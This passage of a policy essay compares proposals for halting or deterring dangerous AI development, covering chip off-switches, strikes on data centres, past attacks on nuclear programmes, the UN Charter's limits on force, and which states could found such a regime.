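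MSADS relies much more heavily on switches. Its proponent suggests letting about 30% of members, or perhaps more, shut down computing facilities by acting together. This threshold would prevent a small group from abusing the power and make it hard for a violator's allies to block its use.

A switch that waits for a shutdown signal is useless if the operator can block the signal. A licensed chip is harder to keep running, because it eventually stops if the operator blocks the signal that renews its licence. But an ordinary communications fault could also stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong, unless each licence lasted long enough to cover the repair.

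Any off-switch would also be a target for thieves. Someone who stole the codes could disable a country's AI without firing a shot, or demand a ransom. False alarms are another danger, and the risk depends heavily on how many governments have to agree. Suppose 20 governments each have a 1% chance a year of deciding on a shutdown by mistake. If any one of them could act alone, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be about 18%:

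1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

If six had to agree, the chance would be about one in 30 million, provided their mistakes were independent. But allies share intelligence, so one convincing false report could mislead all six. In that case, a temporary shutdown would do much less damage than a permanent one.

Deliberate abuse of the off switches may be harder to prevent. The chips that train AI can also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, so a country planning a war would be tempted to turn off its enemy's chips first. The enemy, fearing this, might keep a secret reserve of chips or disable its switches, and either would look like preparation for a breakout. The switches also wouldn't affect the millions of chips already made without them.

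Remote siting needs no new technology. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Cold War practice of placing missile silos far from cities. Remote siting would protect more people if the site also had its own power supply, so that an attacker would not have to cut off a town's electricity. MSADS would combine remote sites with destruction mechanisms installed in advance, but it would begin with existing training centres, wherever they are.

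Fewer deaths would not necessarily make an attack acceptable. Delaney warns that a government might see an attack on its AI infrastructure as more serious than the attacker intended, because so much of the country's economic and military power depends on that infrastructure. Remote sites and off-switches both allow intervention with fewer deaths, which makes the threat to intervene easier to believe but may also make governments quicker to act on it.

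### Would a nuclear power accept a strike?

Delaney extends the list of possible attacks well beyond the MAIM ladder. His list escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the United States. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the methods near the top of the list.

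Delaney also gives reasons why the United States might back down after an attack. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. And if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably agree to slow its own programme too, so an American president could present the outcome as a mutual deal. But American hawks might call any concession a surrender, and Washington might not take China's warnings seriously, since many past Chinese "final warnings" came to little. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing its own, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate.

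MSADS describes a more alarming scenario, in which Russia attacks. The United States pulls far ahead in AI and does not let others see how it uses its computing power. Russian leaders come to fear for their nuclear forces, or fear that the Americans will lose control of their AI. They start with small attacks to test American intentions. If the United States does not respond with a believable promise of safety, Russia fires conventional missiles at AI infrastructure, in salvos of increasing size. If those also fail, it turns to limited nuclear salvos. The proposal adds that even China, which has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, might act similarly under enough pressure.

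The scenario shows how each step could seem reasonable to a frightened government, but the later steps are much less convincing. American commanders would have minutes to decide whether incoming missiles carried nuclear warheads, and might not wait to find out. A Russian leader would know this, and would be risking Russia's destruction today to avoid domination later. Nobody has tested whether a nuclear exchange between major powers could stay limited.

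The scenario also conflicts with the proposal's assumption that, even after AGI arrives, a country like the United States would need more than three to five years to gain a decisive military advantage. The proponent expects this because nuclear forces are much easier to preserve than to neutralise. If so, Russia, with one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, would have years to protect its weapons before it had any reason to attack. For the scenario to occur, Russian leaders would have to be badly mistaken about their own security, or be afraid mainly of an AI that nobody controls.

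Leaders can be mistaken, and warnings about AI could make their mistakes more dangerous. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines what makes preventive war over AGI more or less likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from this work that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Advisers then have to choose between informing leaders about the technology and keeping quiet. MSADS would have European governments announce thresholds for intervention, partly to shock other countries into recognising the danger. If this worked, it would make their threats more believable but could also persuade a frightened rival to strike first.

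France has a leading role in MSADS. The plan's proponent argues that France could threaten conventional missile strikes on another country's data centres, including American ones, without provoking nuclear retaliation. Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without a nuclear response. Any country that responded to such strikes with nuclear weapons would become isolated. France could also retaliate with its own nuclear arsenal, which the proponent thinks could destroy about half of the American economy. The strikes would come only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed, so the United States would have had several chances to negotiate.

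The comparison with Ukraine is weak. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and Russia responds with heavy conventional attacks. France would be starting the fighting. Its nuclear weapons might deter a nuclear response, but they would do little to prevent a conventional or economic one, because using them would invite France's own destruction.

France may also lack the means. Its conventional forces are much smaller than those of the United States or China, and Mazarr doubts that even those two could carry out a large attack of this kind on each other. France's only intercontinental missiles are on submarines and carry nuclear warheads. If France put conventional warheads on them, the United States could not tell them from nuclear ones in flight. The proponent remains unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm. Trade measures and a place at the negotiating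 table look like much more credible ways for France to apply pressure than missiles.

### Hardening and dispersal

A country that expected an attack could bury its data centres or spread its chips across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues think burial would be a poor investment. Building underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. The largest computers would be difficult to cool underground and nearly impossible to expand later. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the project during construction or threaten something else the country valued.

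The delay may matter more than the cost. A site that takes 18 months to build above ground would take four and a half to seven and a half years to build underground. Rivals would probably notice the digging and would know that their chance to strike was running out. Building underground could therefore provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, unless the country could retaliate strongly enough to deter it. Mazarr wants the United States to preserve its ability to retaliate, which he regards as the real source of nuclear peace in the Cold War.

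Dispersal is quicker and harder to see. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any site it strikes. If a country keeps 100,000 H100s in one place, it has a 10% chance of keeping them all and a 90% chance of losing everything. If it divides them equally among ten sites, the chance that at least one survives rises to about 65%:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

But a single surviving site would have only 10,000 chips, which would take nine and a half months rather than 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Dispersal would therefore make the project harder to end but easier to delay, and the attacker would gain months to negotiate or strike again.

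The attacker would also have to do much more damage. The MAIM ladder places a strike on one data centre a rung below a large attack on many, which it groups with wider hostilities. If a country had dispersed its chips, an attacker's first strike could reach that top rung. Delaney notes that a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could set back AI development by years, even if it had moved to hardened or scattered sites. Protecting chips more thoroughly from conventional attack leaves a country's rivals fewer options short of nuclear weapons.

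## Has force stopped weapons programmes before, and would the law allow it here?

States have bombed, hacked and sabotaged one another's nuclear programmes since 1942. Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal, MAIM, to one of these campaigns, the American effort against Iran. Some of the attacks delayed the programmes they targeted, but few ended one on their own, and several left outsiders knowing less about what the target was doing.

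### Iraq, 1981 to 2003

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied and Iraq had not yet started. Israel believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. It argued that it had to strike before the reactor was running, because a later attack could have spread radiation over Baghdad. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

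Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Although Iraq ran the programme very inefficiently, within ten years it was close to being able to build a bomb. Her 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had wanted the reactor for know-how, not as a source of plutonium for weapons.

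Defenders of the raid can reply that this know-how would have made a later plutonium programme faster, though nobody can test that claim. But the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed were what stopped Iraq's programme. American aircraft bombed many nuclear sites during the war, but many bombs missed, and some sites escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors then found and dismantled much of what the bombing had left.

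In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at a uranium enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. According to Fuhrmann, the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods. It also supported the inspections, which continued afterwards.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, saying they wanted to degrade its weapons of mass destruction. They seem to have hit only one site linked to the nuclear programme, a plant that held machine tools useful for making centrifuges. The inspectors had left just before the attack, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years, so foreign governments had to guess what it was doing. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, largely because of weapons programmes that Iraq turned out to have abandoned.

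### Syria's reactor and Stuxnet

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 comes closest to a clean success. Syria was secretly building the reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help and had not yet loaded any fuel. After the attack, Syria bulldozed the ruins and never rebuilt it. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because the project depended on one building and a foreign supplier, and the Syrian government preferred hiding its loss to retaliating. Civil war broke out less than four years later, so it is hard to say how much of the lasting effect came from the raid.

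The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. It made them spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 machines. The worm killed nobody and started no war, so it is a good example of what MAIM's milder steps might look like. Analysts still disagree about how much time Iran lost, but its enrichment capacity grew a great deal over the next few years.

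### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel began a 12-day campaign against Iran's nuclear programme and armed forces, and the United States joined it. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists, according to *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (Georgia Tech, 2025), an article by two political scientists.

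Until that day, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been keeping track of Iran's uranium. It last estimated the most highly enriched part at 440.9 kilograms, and EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot update that figure. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms of this material would be enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further, so the stockpile could supply about ten.

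The attack also prevented the IAEA from inspecting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

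A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab countries, and closed the Strait of Hormuz. Fuhrmann had mentioned such retaliation years earlier as a possible consequence of bombing Iran. The nuclear programme was only one cause of the war. But the attackers hit nuclear sites again, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes, so the strikes of 2025 had not resolved the dispute over the programme.

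Negotiators produced a draft agreement in June that would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two sides disagreed almost immediately about what they had accepted. The head of the IAEA said the deal gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July. In September, Iran called it "irrational" to expect routine inspections during continuous aggression, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

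By mid-November the war had reached a stalemate that *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) describes as almost impossible for either side to break. Iran had still not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in 2025, and their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran also insisted that its enriched uranium would not leave the country (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

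The attacks probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium considerably. Inspections had not restrained Iran very well, since the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its obligations the day before the bombing began. But nobody outside Iran can now account for its uranium stockpile, which inspectors could measure before the attacks. If a state bombed a declared data centre, outsiders could likewise lose track of the chips that survived.

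### What larger collections of cases show

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime raids modestly delayed the target's programme. Attacks during wars were less effective, because they often failed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The raids that caused a delay came well before a nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support.

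The sixteen attacks are not independent tests of whether force works, because in Fuhrmann's survey all the attacks on states without nuclear weapons targeted the programmes of four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the average result probably overstates how well force would work as a general policy.

In an earlier statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined attacks that governments carried out or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged. Fear of retaliation or condemnation made no clear difference.

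Individual cases complicate that last finding. President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and the United States considered attacking North Korea's in 1994. Fuhrmann writes that the expected military consequences helped to stop both attacks. India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. In 2007, George W. Bush declined to order a US strike on the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". These cases are consistent with the finding if such fears determine the outcome in some close cases but explain less of the overall pattern than the size of the threat does.

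Killing scientists has an even weaker record. Two political scientists writing for Georgia Tech have collected nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to hold back a weapons programme. They doubt that assassination works, since Iran may have thousands more experts and a killing can strengthen public support for the programme. Assassination has still been the most common method of attack, ahead of air strikes and sabotage, according to Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2024), which covers attacks from 1942 to 2023.

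### How much of this applies to AI?

The targets were weaker than the countries that lead in AI. None of the four had nuclear weapons when it was attacked, and none was a democracy. The closest case to an exception in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona plant, which missed by a wide margin. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but did not. The record therefore contains no successful attack on a nuclear power's weapons programme, the closest parallel to a strike on American or Chinese AI.

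Successful attackers also had few buildings to destroy. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on a single site. Fuhrmann listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy in Iran, and rated the chance of success there as much lower. A country with dozens of large data centres would be even harder to attack successfully, although a project that needed one enormous cluster would be as exposed as Iraq's Osirak reactor was.

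Knowledge survived nearly all of these attacks, and it would survive an attack on AI even more easily because models are so easy to copy. Hardware may be different. Iran could make its own centrifuges, but hardly any country can make advanced AI chips, so a state that lost most of its chips might wait a long time for replacements. Better algorithms would make up for some of the loss. If an attack destroyed 90% of a country's chips and the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the country would be back where it started in about two years without buying a single new chip:

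log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

That delay could be useful if governments spent it negotiating, but much less so if the country spent it building in secret. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack is most likely to deter a state that is just starting a nuclear programme, because rebuilding looks too expensive. An attack may speed up the programme of a state that has already mastered the technology, because that state has more to build on and powerful people with a stake in continuing. The leading AI countries are clearly closer to the second kind of state.

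A strike may also drive a weapons programme into hiding. Eisenstadt, an analyst at the Washington Institute, expected Iran to respond to a strike by rebuilding in hidden or deeply buried sites, and thought attackers might need to strike again over months or years. Hidden AI sites with thousands of chips could be very hard to find. The 1993 strike on Zaafaraniyah, in Iraq, suggests a better use of force, in which a limited attack punishes obstruction while inspectors stay in the country. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, so it had little choice.

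### What the UN Charter forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both using force against another state and threatening to use it. The ban on threats complicates any deterrence regime. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. A government could therefore break the Charter just by publicly threatening to bomb a rival's data centre.

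Much of an escalation ladder falls outside the ban, however.

| Response | Does Article 2(4) forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Export controls and sanctions | No, though they may break trade agreements |
| Espionage | No, though it breaks the target's own laws |
| Cyberattack that corrupts a model or deletes data | Lawyers disagree |
| Cyberattack that wrecks equipment, as Stuxnet did | Probably, if the damage resembles that of a physical attack |
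| Missile strike or armed raid | Yes, without a recognised justification |

A state's main legal justifications for using force are self-defence, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and the consent of the state where it acts.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this to mean that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many others accept that it can act against an imminent attack, and they usually cite the *Caroline* affair. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later argued that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

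Under this test, a pre-emptive strike may be legal, but a preventive one is not. Israel's raid on Osirak was preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and the reactor was not yet running.

Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, read "imminent" more loosely. They consider how serious and how likely the attack is, and whether the victim will get another chance to stop it. This reading suits a fast AI breakout much better, since a state might have only weeks to act. It is also easier to abuse, because a frightened government can nearly always claim that this is its last chance.

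Attackers would also have to obey the laws of war, which apply even to a justified use of force. The MAIM ladder includes strikes on power plants that supply data centres. Striking a nuclear plant could violate Article 56 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which protects nuclear power stations where an attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The article has exceptions, and the United States has never ratified the protocol.

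### How other states have judged such attacks

Condemnation of the Osirak raid was close to unanimous. In Resolution 487, adopted on 19 June 1981, the Security Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Britain, speaking for the European Community, rejected Israel's claim of self-defence. The United States voted for the resolution and briefly withheld four fighter aircraft from Israel, but it opposed harsher punishment, and the Council imposed no sanctions.

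After Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor, only Iran, Russia and North Korea promptly condemned Israel in public. Syria had been hiding the reactor from inspectors and barely complained. Horschig finds this typical, because the international response depends heavily on whether the target complains, and it rarely goes beyond words. Complaining does not guarantee a response, though, and other governments largely ignored Iran's repeated complaints about Iraqi attacks on Bushehr in the 1980s.

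States disagreed about whether the strikes on Iran in June 2025 were legal. Israel described its operation as pre-emptive, but The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* pointed out that it had not set out a clear legal case and that Prime Minister Netanyahu's speech suggested preventive self-defence. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the attacks as a violation of international law. President Macron of France shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a bomb but said that the American strikes had no legal basis. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, did not condemn any state.

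The law may therefore be weakening in practice, but political support for a few attacks does not create a new legal right. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, warned that the American strikes might set a precedent that nuclear-armed powers could use to justify preventive attacks. China or Russia could cite it against an American AI project as easily as the United States could against one of theirs.

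The safest legal route would be through the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can order sanctions or authorise force once it decides that a situation threatens the peace, even if there has been no armed attack. It used Chapter VII in 1990 to authorise the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and could in principle declare an uncontrolled AI project such a threat.

The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a UN Security Council decision to authorise force, so the Council would almost certainly not authorise it against either of the leading AI powers. The Council could be more useful against a smaller country. If the United States and China both supported a ban, as they would under MIRI's draft, they would only need to keep Russia, France and Britain from using their vetoes and win enough votes from the Council's other members.

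### Could building superintelligence count as an attack?

MIRI argues that self-defence may require pre-emption against superintelligence, because a state that waited for an attack might be unable to resist it. The risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues describe makes this a serious moral argument, but the size of a danger does not make it imminent. Before a training run could hurt anyone, the model would have to prove as capable as rival states feared, and its owner would then have to use it against them or lose control of it.

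The legal case for force is strongest if the owner intends to dominate others. Suppose a government expels inspectors, announces that it will soon be able to disarm its rivals, and continues after sanctions and talks fail. Some lawyers who use the looser test of imminence might accept a strike in the last weeks that the project remained vulnerable. They would be much less likely to accept a strike against a company that had merely trained a model above the legal limit.

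Loss of control, which worries MIRI most, is a poor basis for claiming self-defence. If a government builds an AI that later escapes its control, nobody has decided to attack anyone. The government is more like a country with a dangerously faulty dam upstream of its neighbours. A plea called necessity lets a state break some international obligations to escape a grave and imminent peril. But it cannot excuse aggression, because most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, meaning a rule that states cannot exempt themselves from.

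The middle-power agreement would go further than MIRI by declaring the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence against it. The International Court of Justice has defined "armed attack" much more narrowly. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack, and research inside a country's own borders is much less like an armed attack than that.

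A coalition's declaration could still have some influence, because customary law might slowly change if many governments repeatedly treated such research as an attack and others accepted this. But the countries most likely to be targets would object, and a fast race might be over long before the law changed. Other governments would also have good reason to resist the change, since a state could use the same argument to justify bombing a rival over its biology laboratories or missile tests.

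### Can states agree in advance to be attacked?

Consent is a more promising legal basis, because a government can lawfully invite foreign troops into its territory, and a treaty can give some of that permission in advance. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Under MIRI's draft, members would similarly accept in advance that others may take forcible measures against prohibited projects.

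The difficulty comes when a government that signed such a treaty changes its mind. In 1960, Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to protect its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, and lawyers still dispute whether the treaty ever permitted force. Many would say that a state must consent at the time force is used, whatever an earlier government signed. A state attempting a breakout would certainly withdraw its consent, and might also leave the treaty.

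A country's consent to a narrow measure would be easier to defend than its consent to being bombed. If a country let others hold an off-switch for its chips, and a treaty specified exactly when they could use it, they could stop a project without sending forces across a border. If the country had also placed its chips abroad, the host country could act on its own territory. The country would have to agree to either arrangement before it had a reason to refuse.

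A treaty could not authorise force against a country that never joined. Under the law of treaties, an agreement cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty. A coalition could refuse to trade with an outsider or take the matter to the Security Council. If it bombed the outsider's data centres without a valid claim of self-defence, it would be committing an armed attack, and the outsider would have the right to fight back.

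## Who would design the regime, and who would have to join?

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a regime needs founders whom other states have reason to follow. MIRI would start with the United States and China. The middle-power agreement would start with a coalition that includes neither, and MSADS would start with France, Britain and the European Union. MAIM needs no founders, because each great power acts for itself. The United Nations could also sponsor a regime. It has more legitimacy than the other possible founders, but it controls no chips, markets or armed forces of its own.

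### The United States and China together

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and a halt could not last without both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the others, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two would therefore need nearly every other country to join.

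The United States and China would have a lot to bargain with, since they own most of the world's AI computing power and produce more than 40% of global GDP. Scher and colleagues expect other states to sign as they come to understand the danger. Under their proposal, the two countries would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions if that failed. A country that could never build superintelligence gives up little by joining, and gains some assurance that nobody else will build it. But a few countries might prefer to stay out and welcome the laboratories and researchers displaced by the treaty. Because few people can advance frontier AI, even a small number of researchers moving there could matter.

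It is harder to explain why the superpowers would start such a regime. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its plan to wartime alliances between enemies. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Communists and Nationalists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. If American and Chinese leaders saw superintelligence as a threat of that size, their rivalry would matter less. MIRI also uses the comparison to explain why deterrence alone would not be enough. Some governments or companies may want superintelligence so much that no threat would deter them, so the coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build it.

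MIRI cites only cases in which rivals did unite. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an alliance against Germany, and Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead. Britain and the Soviet Union became allies only after Germany had invaded Soviet territory. Governments that wait for an equally clear sign of the threat from superintelligence may wait too long, and MIRI accepts that critics can reasonably call that threat unclear. The coalitions MIRI cites also lasted ten years at most, whereas a halt might have to last for decades.

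The United States would give up more than China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the country would lose its technological lead under their agreement. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could hold AI talks because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). A government that thinks it can hold talks because it is ahead will be reluctant to give up that lead, although it would get better terms now than after China had caught up.

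### A coalition of middle powers

The middle-power coalition would have large markets and important parts of the chip supply chain. ASML is Dutch, South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials and machines that chip factories use.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country could sign with little risk, because no member would have to confront a superpower while the coalition was weak. Other governments would also see from each signature that they would not be acting alone.

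The table uses rounded estimates for 2025, when world GDP was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates and the population was about 8.23 billion.

| | GDP ($ trillion) | Share of world GDP | Population (millions) | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 21.1 | 18.0% | 450 | 5.5% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.7% | 123 | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 3.4% | 70 | 0.9% |
| Canada | 2.3 | 2.0% | 41 | 0.5% |
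| South Korea | 1.9 | 1.6% | 52 | 0.6% |
| Australia | 1.8 | 1.5% | 28 | 0.3% |
| **All of the above** | **35.4** | **30%** | **764** | **9%** |
| India | 4.1 | 3.5% | 1,464 | 17.8% |
| **All of the above with India** | **39.5** | **34%** | **2,228** | **27%** |
| EU and India only | 25.2 | 21.5% | 1,914 | 23% |
| United States and China | 50.0 | 43% | 1,763 | 21% |

The EU and the five other rich countries easily pass the GDP test but have less than half the population they need, a shortfall of about 880 million people. India could fill that gap by itself, and the EU and India could bring the agreement into force without anyone else. Without India, the group would need Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, and if any of those refused, it would have to recruit other large countries instead.

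India would have a strong bargaining position. It has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers unfair because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. It would probably object to an AI treaty that preserved the leading countries' advantage, and might ask for chips, technology or a large say in decisions in return for joining.

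The population test makes it harder for rich countries to claim to speak for the world, but it is a poor measure of power over AI. Pakistan and Nigeria would help the coalition reach its threshold without giving it much influence over chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has less than 1% of world GDP and about 0.3% of its population, so its membership would add little to either total.

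### Could Washington pick off the members?

Private American offers could break up the coalition because a small member may see little loss in leaving. Suppose a small country values a successful halt at 10 and thinks its departure would lower the coalition's chance of success by five percentage points. Staying is then worth only 0.5 to it (10 × 0.05), and any American offer worth more than that would tempt it to leave. India's departure might lower the chance by 40 points, so if India also valued a halt at 10, it would want at least 4 to leave.

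Washington could therefore persuade small members to leave by offering them little, and enough of these departures would do as much damage as losing India. The plan's proponents admit that their first version did not deal with this problem, and they suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. A penalty of 2 would raise what Washington had to offer the small country from 0.5 to 2.5, but each departure would leave fewer members to penalize the next country that left.

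The proponents rely more on conviction. If a government believes that even the best outcome of the race would leave its country under the control of an American victor, it might value a halt at 100 instead of 10, which would raise the small country's price to 5 without any penalty. The coalition's strength therefore depends on how seriously its members take the danger. Governments that joined mainly for trade benefits would probably be the first to leave.

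### Taiwan

Any founder would need a way to monitor or influence TSMC's factories, most of which are in Taiwan. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, Taiwan is not a UN member, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. If the United States and China led the regime, inspectors would have to watch Taiwanese factories from the start, but China would refuse to let Taiwan sign as a state, and Taiwan would not want Chinese inspectors in its most valuable plants.

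Negotiators could include Taiwan without settling its political status. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States. Inspectors from other countries could visit its chip factories on similar terms.

Taiwan's larger worry would be that the superpowers might strike a bargain at its expense. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* reports that the White House's May 2026 account of the Beijing visit did not mention Taiwan, although the subject had reportedly been prominent in private talks. A halt would also reduce demand for new AI chips, weakening one of the reasons other countries have for protecting Taiwan.

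A middle-power coalition would make an even harder request of Taiwan, to stop selling chips to the United States, which supplies most of its weapons. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse. The coalition could still withhold ASML's machines, but that would slow the construction of new factories much more than production at existing ones.

### France, Britain and the European Union

MSADS relies on Europe because European governments get on better with Washington and Beijing than those two do with each other. Its proponent also thinks European governments have more to gain from cooperation, since they do not expect to win the AI race. The founders might be Europe's largest economies, or just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which would bring in ASML. Canada, Japan and South Korea could join later, and eventually the superpowers.

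The group could start by building a shared research centre, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN or on Intelsat, which ran the first international network of communications satellites. This would be useful even if neither superpower joined, because members could bargain together for access to frontier AI and mediate between the two.

The European Coal and Steel Community is the plan's precedent for quick action. France proposed it in May 1950, six countries signed the treaty 11 months later, and its institutions were working by August 1952. But those countries already had the coal and steel industries they were pooling. Europe has only a small part of the world's frontier computing power, so the new organisation would control little until the United States or China joined.

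France and Britain have nuclear forces, which the plan would make harder to destroy, for instance by adding land-based French missiles. But the proponent doubts that France would put serious pressure on other countries before AI was doing a large share of AI research. By then the leaders might already be extending their lead, and Europe's position in the supply chain would be worth less.

If broad cooperation fails, the proponent tentatively favors an American-led alliance of democracies that would pool computing power and researchers in one project, then pause once AI could automate much of the research. China would have good reason to see this as a bid for dominance. The proponent also warns that a coalition with a large lead might prefer to exploit it rather than stay open to new members.

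### Rules from practice, or from the United Nations

Under MAIM, rules would emerge from what states did and what their rivals tolerated. If one country sabotaged another's training run and the victim only protested, others would learn roughly how much sabotage they could get away with. No country could block the process by refusing to sign, and great powers could begin at once, but they would learn each rule through a dangerous incident. Countries without strong spy services or cyber forces would have little influence over the rules, even though a war between the superpowers would harm them too.

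MAIM's proponents would add some organised cooperation against terrorists and rogue states. The United States and China would each secure chips and AI models within its own group of countries. This would require less of the superpowers than a halt, because neither would have to give up an advantage over the other.

The United Nations offers its 193 members a place in the discussion, which could appeal to the populous countries that a Western coalition lacks. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, both limited to non-military matters. The Assembly could also sponsor a treaty without the great powers' consent, as it did in 2017 with the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

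The United States would probably resist a similar effort on AI. At a meeting of Pacific leaders in November 2026, Trump said his government opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The UN looks more useful for widening an agreement the superpowers have already made than for starting one without them.

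### Should middle powers side with the United States?

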